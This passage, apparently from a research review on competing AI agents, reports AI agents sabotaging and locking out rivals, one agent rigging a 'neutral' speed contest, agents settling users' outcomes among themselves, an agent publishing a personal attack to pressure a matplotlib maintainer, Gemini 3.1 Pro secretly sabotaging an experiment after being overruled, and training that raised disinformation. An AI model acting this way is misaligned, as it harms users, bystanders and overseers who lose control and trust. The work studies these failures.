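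The models differed much more in how they ended the conflict. Anthropic distinguishes three endings: force, where one agent locks out the others; passivity, where all but one give up; and truce, where everyone agrees to a resolution. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its episodes, while most episodes with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models usually settled within two hours.

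In some episodes with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent won by force, then restored the others' access and negotiated. Anthropic counts these episodes as truces, so the 98% figure measures how the conflicts ended, not how many involved sabotage. More capable models can also take forceful action faster, which could matter if the damage couldn't be undone.

In the successful negotiations, agents realised that their rivals had conflicting instructions and weren't simply hostile. They removed their harmful code, apologised and asked a person to intervene. Some groups of Mythos 5 agents instead held a contest to see which language ran fastest, and the losers gave up their tasks.

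Fearon's argument about war explains why a contest like this can appeal to every side. If three equally strong agents fight until one locks out the others, each has a one-in-three chance of winning. A fair draw gives each the same chance without four hours of damage. A speed contest is less fair if one language is faster, and in one episode the agent working in Rust, a fast language, looked for a test that would seem neutral but probably favour Rust. The others still accepted the result. An agent that cared only about completing its assigned task would have resumed fighting after losing the contest if it still had a chance of winning the fight.

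The truce may have been better for the agents than for their users. Two agents gave up, which left two of the original instructions unfulfilled, and the agents had decided among themselves which user would get their preferred program. The agents could have avoided this by asking a person to decide.

The models' sabotage seems less likely to be explained by suspicion of a test here than in the vending contest. For example, when Mythos Preview was considering locking out the others, it wrote that this would be "potentially harmful to real colleagues." But one quotation can't show what every model believed, and a model may suspect a test without writing it down.

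The most useful comparison would be to tell the agents at the start that their colleagues had conflicting instructions. If they then negotiated without sabotage, the main cause of the original sabotage would have been a mistaken belief that the others were hostile. A second experiment could give all three agents the same target language, which would remove the conflict but keep the crowded workspace. A third could ask each agent to keep its own version running as long as possible. More sabotage than in the original experiment would be evidence that an open-ended goal makes conflict worse.

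### Putting pressure on people outside the contest

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) also describes a case from outside the laboratory in which an AI agent put pressure on someone who wasn't competing with it. A volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, widely used graphing software, rejected a change submitted by an autonomous AI agent. The agent then published a personal attack on him to try to make him reverse the decision.

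The maintainer was in the agent's way, like the roboticist at the plug, but he was not a rival, since he didn't want anything the agent had. The agent needed him to change his mind, so it pressured him instead of trying to remove him. This happened on the open internet, so a researcher's artificial scenario can't explain it. But it is only one case, and the owner's instructions could have influenced the agent's behaviour.

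A simulated version could separate the effect of the agent's goal from the effect of its instructions. Researchers could give several agents the same rejected change, tell only some of them to do whatever it takes to get it accepted, and count how many in each group pressure the maintainer. But the agents might behave better than they would on the open internet if they suspected a test.

Suspecting a test doesn't always make a model behave better. In a fictional office scenario designed by Lynch and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged an experiment on an AI system in 11 of 20 runs, after its managers overruled its objections to the experiment. It did so in 7 of the 12 runs (58%) in which it wrote that the scenario might be a test, and in 4 of the other 8 (50%). With so few runs, that difference could easily be due to chance.

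Lynch and colleagues also searched for scenarios that would produce misconduct, and adjusted this one partly by trying it on Gemini 3.1 Pro. That model's rate of sabotage here is therefore a poor guide to how often it would do this in ordinary use. Ten of the other models never secretly sabotaged the experiment in 200 runs combined, but they might have done so if the scenario had been adjusted by trying it on them.

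### Training models to win an audience

In the experiments so far, researchers put already-trained models into competition. In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), Batu El and James Zou instead trained language models to compete to win over simulated customers, voters and social-media users, using the audience's choices to decide which messages to reinforce.

| Audience | Gain from training | What increased with it |
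|---|---|---|
| Customers | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Voters | 4.9% more of the vote | 22.3% more disinformation |
| Social-media users | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation |

These are relative increases, so the last figure means that disinformation nearly tripled, not that most posts contained it. The models became less truthful even though they were instructed to stick to the facts, probably because the audience rewarded persuasive messages and could not penalise false ones, so training strengthened whatever made a message win.

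The models' competition for votes was zero-sum, but they misled the audience rather than each other. Each message had to be more persuasive than its rival's. El and Zou's results don't show whether the rivalry caused the dishonesty, since a model trained to persuade people without a competitor might also learn to exaggerate. Training one group of models on head-to-head choices and another on separate ratings from the same audience would test this. Giving some audiences a fact-checker would show whether the models still became less honest when false claims lost them votes.
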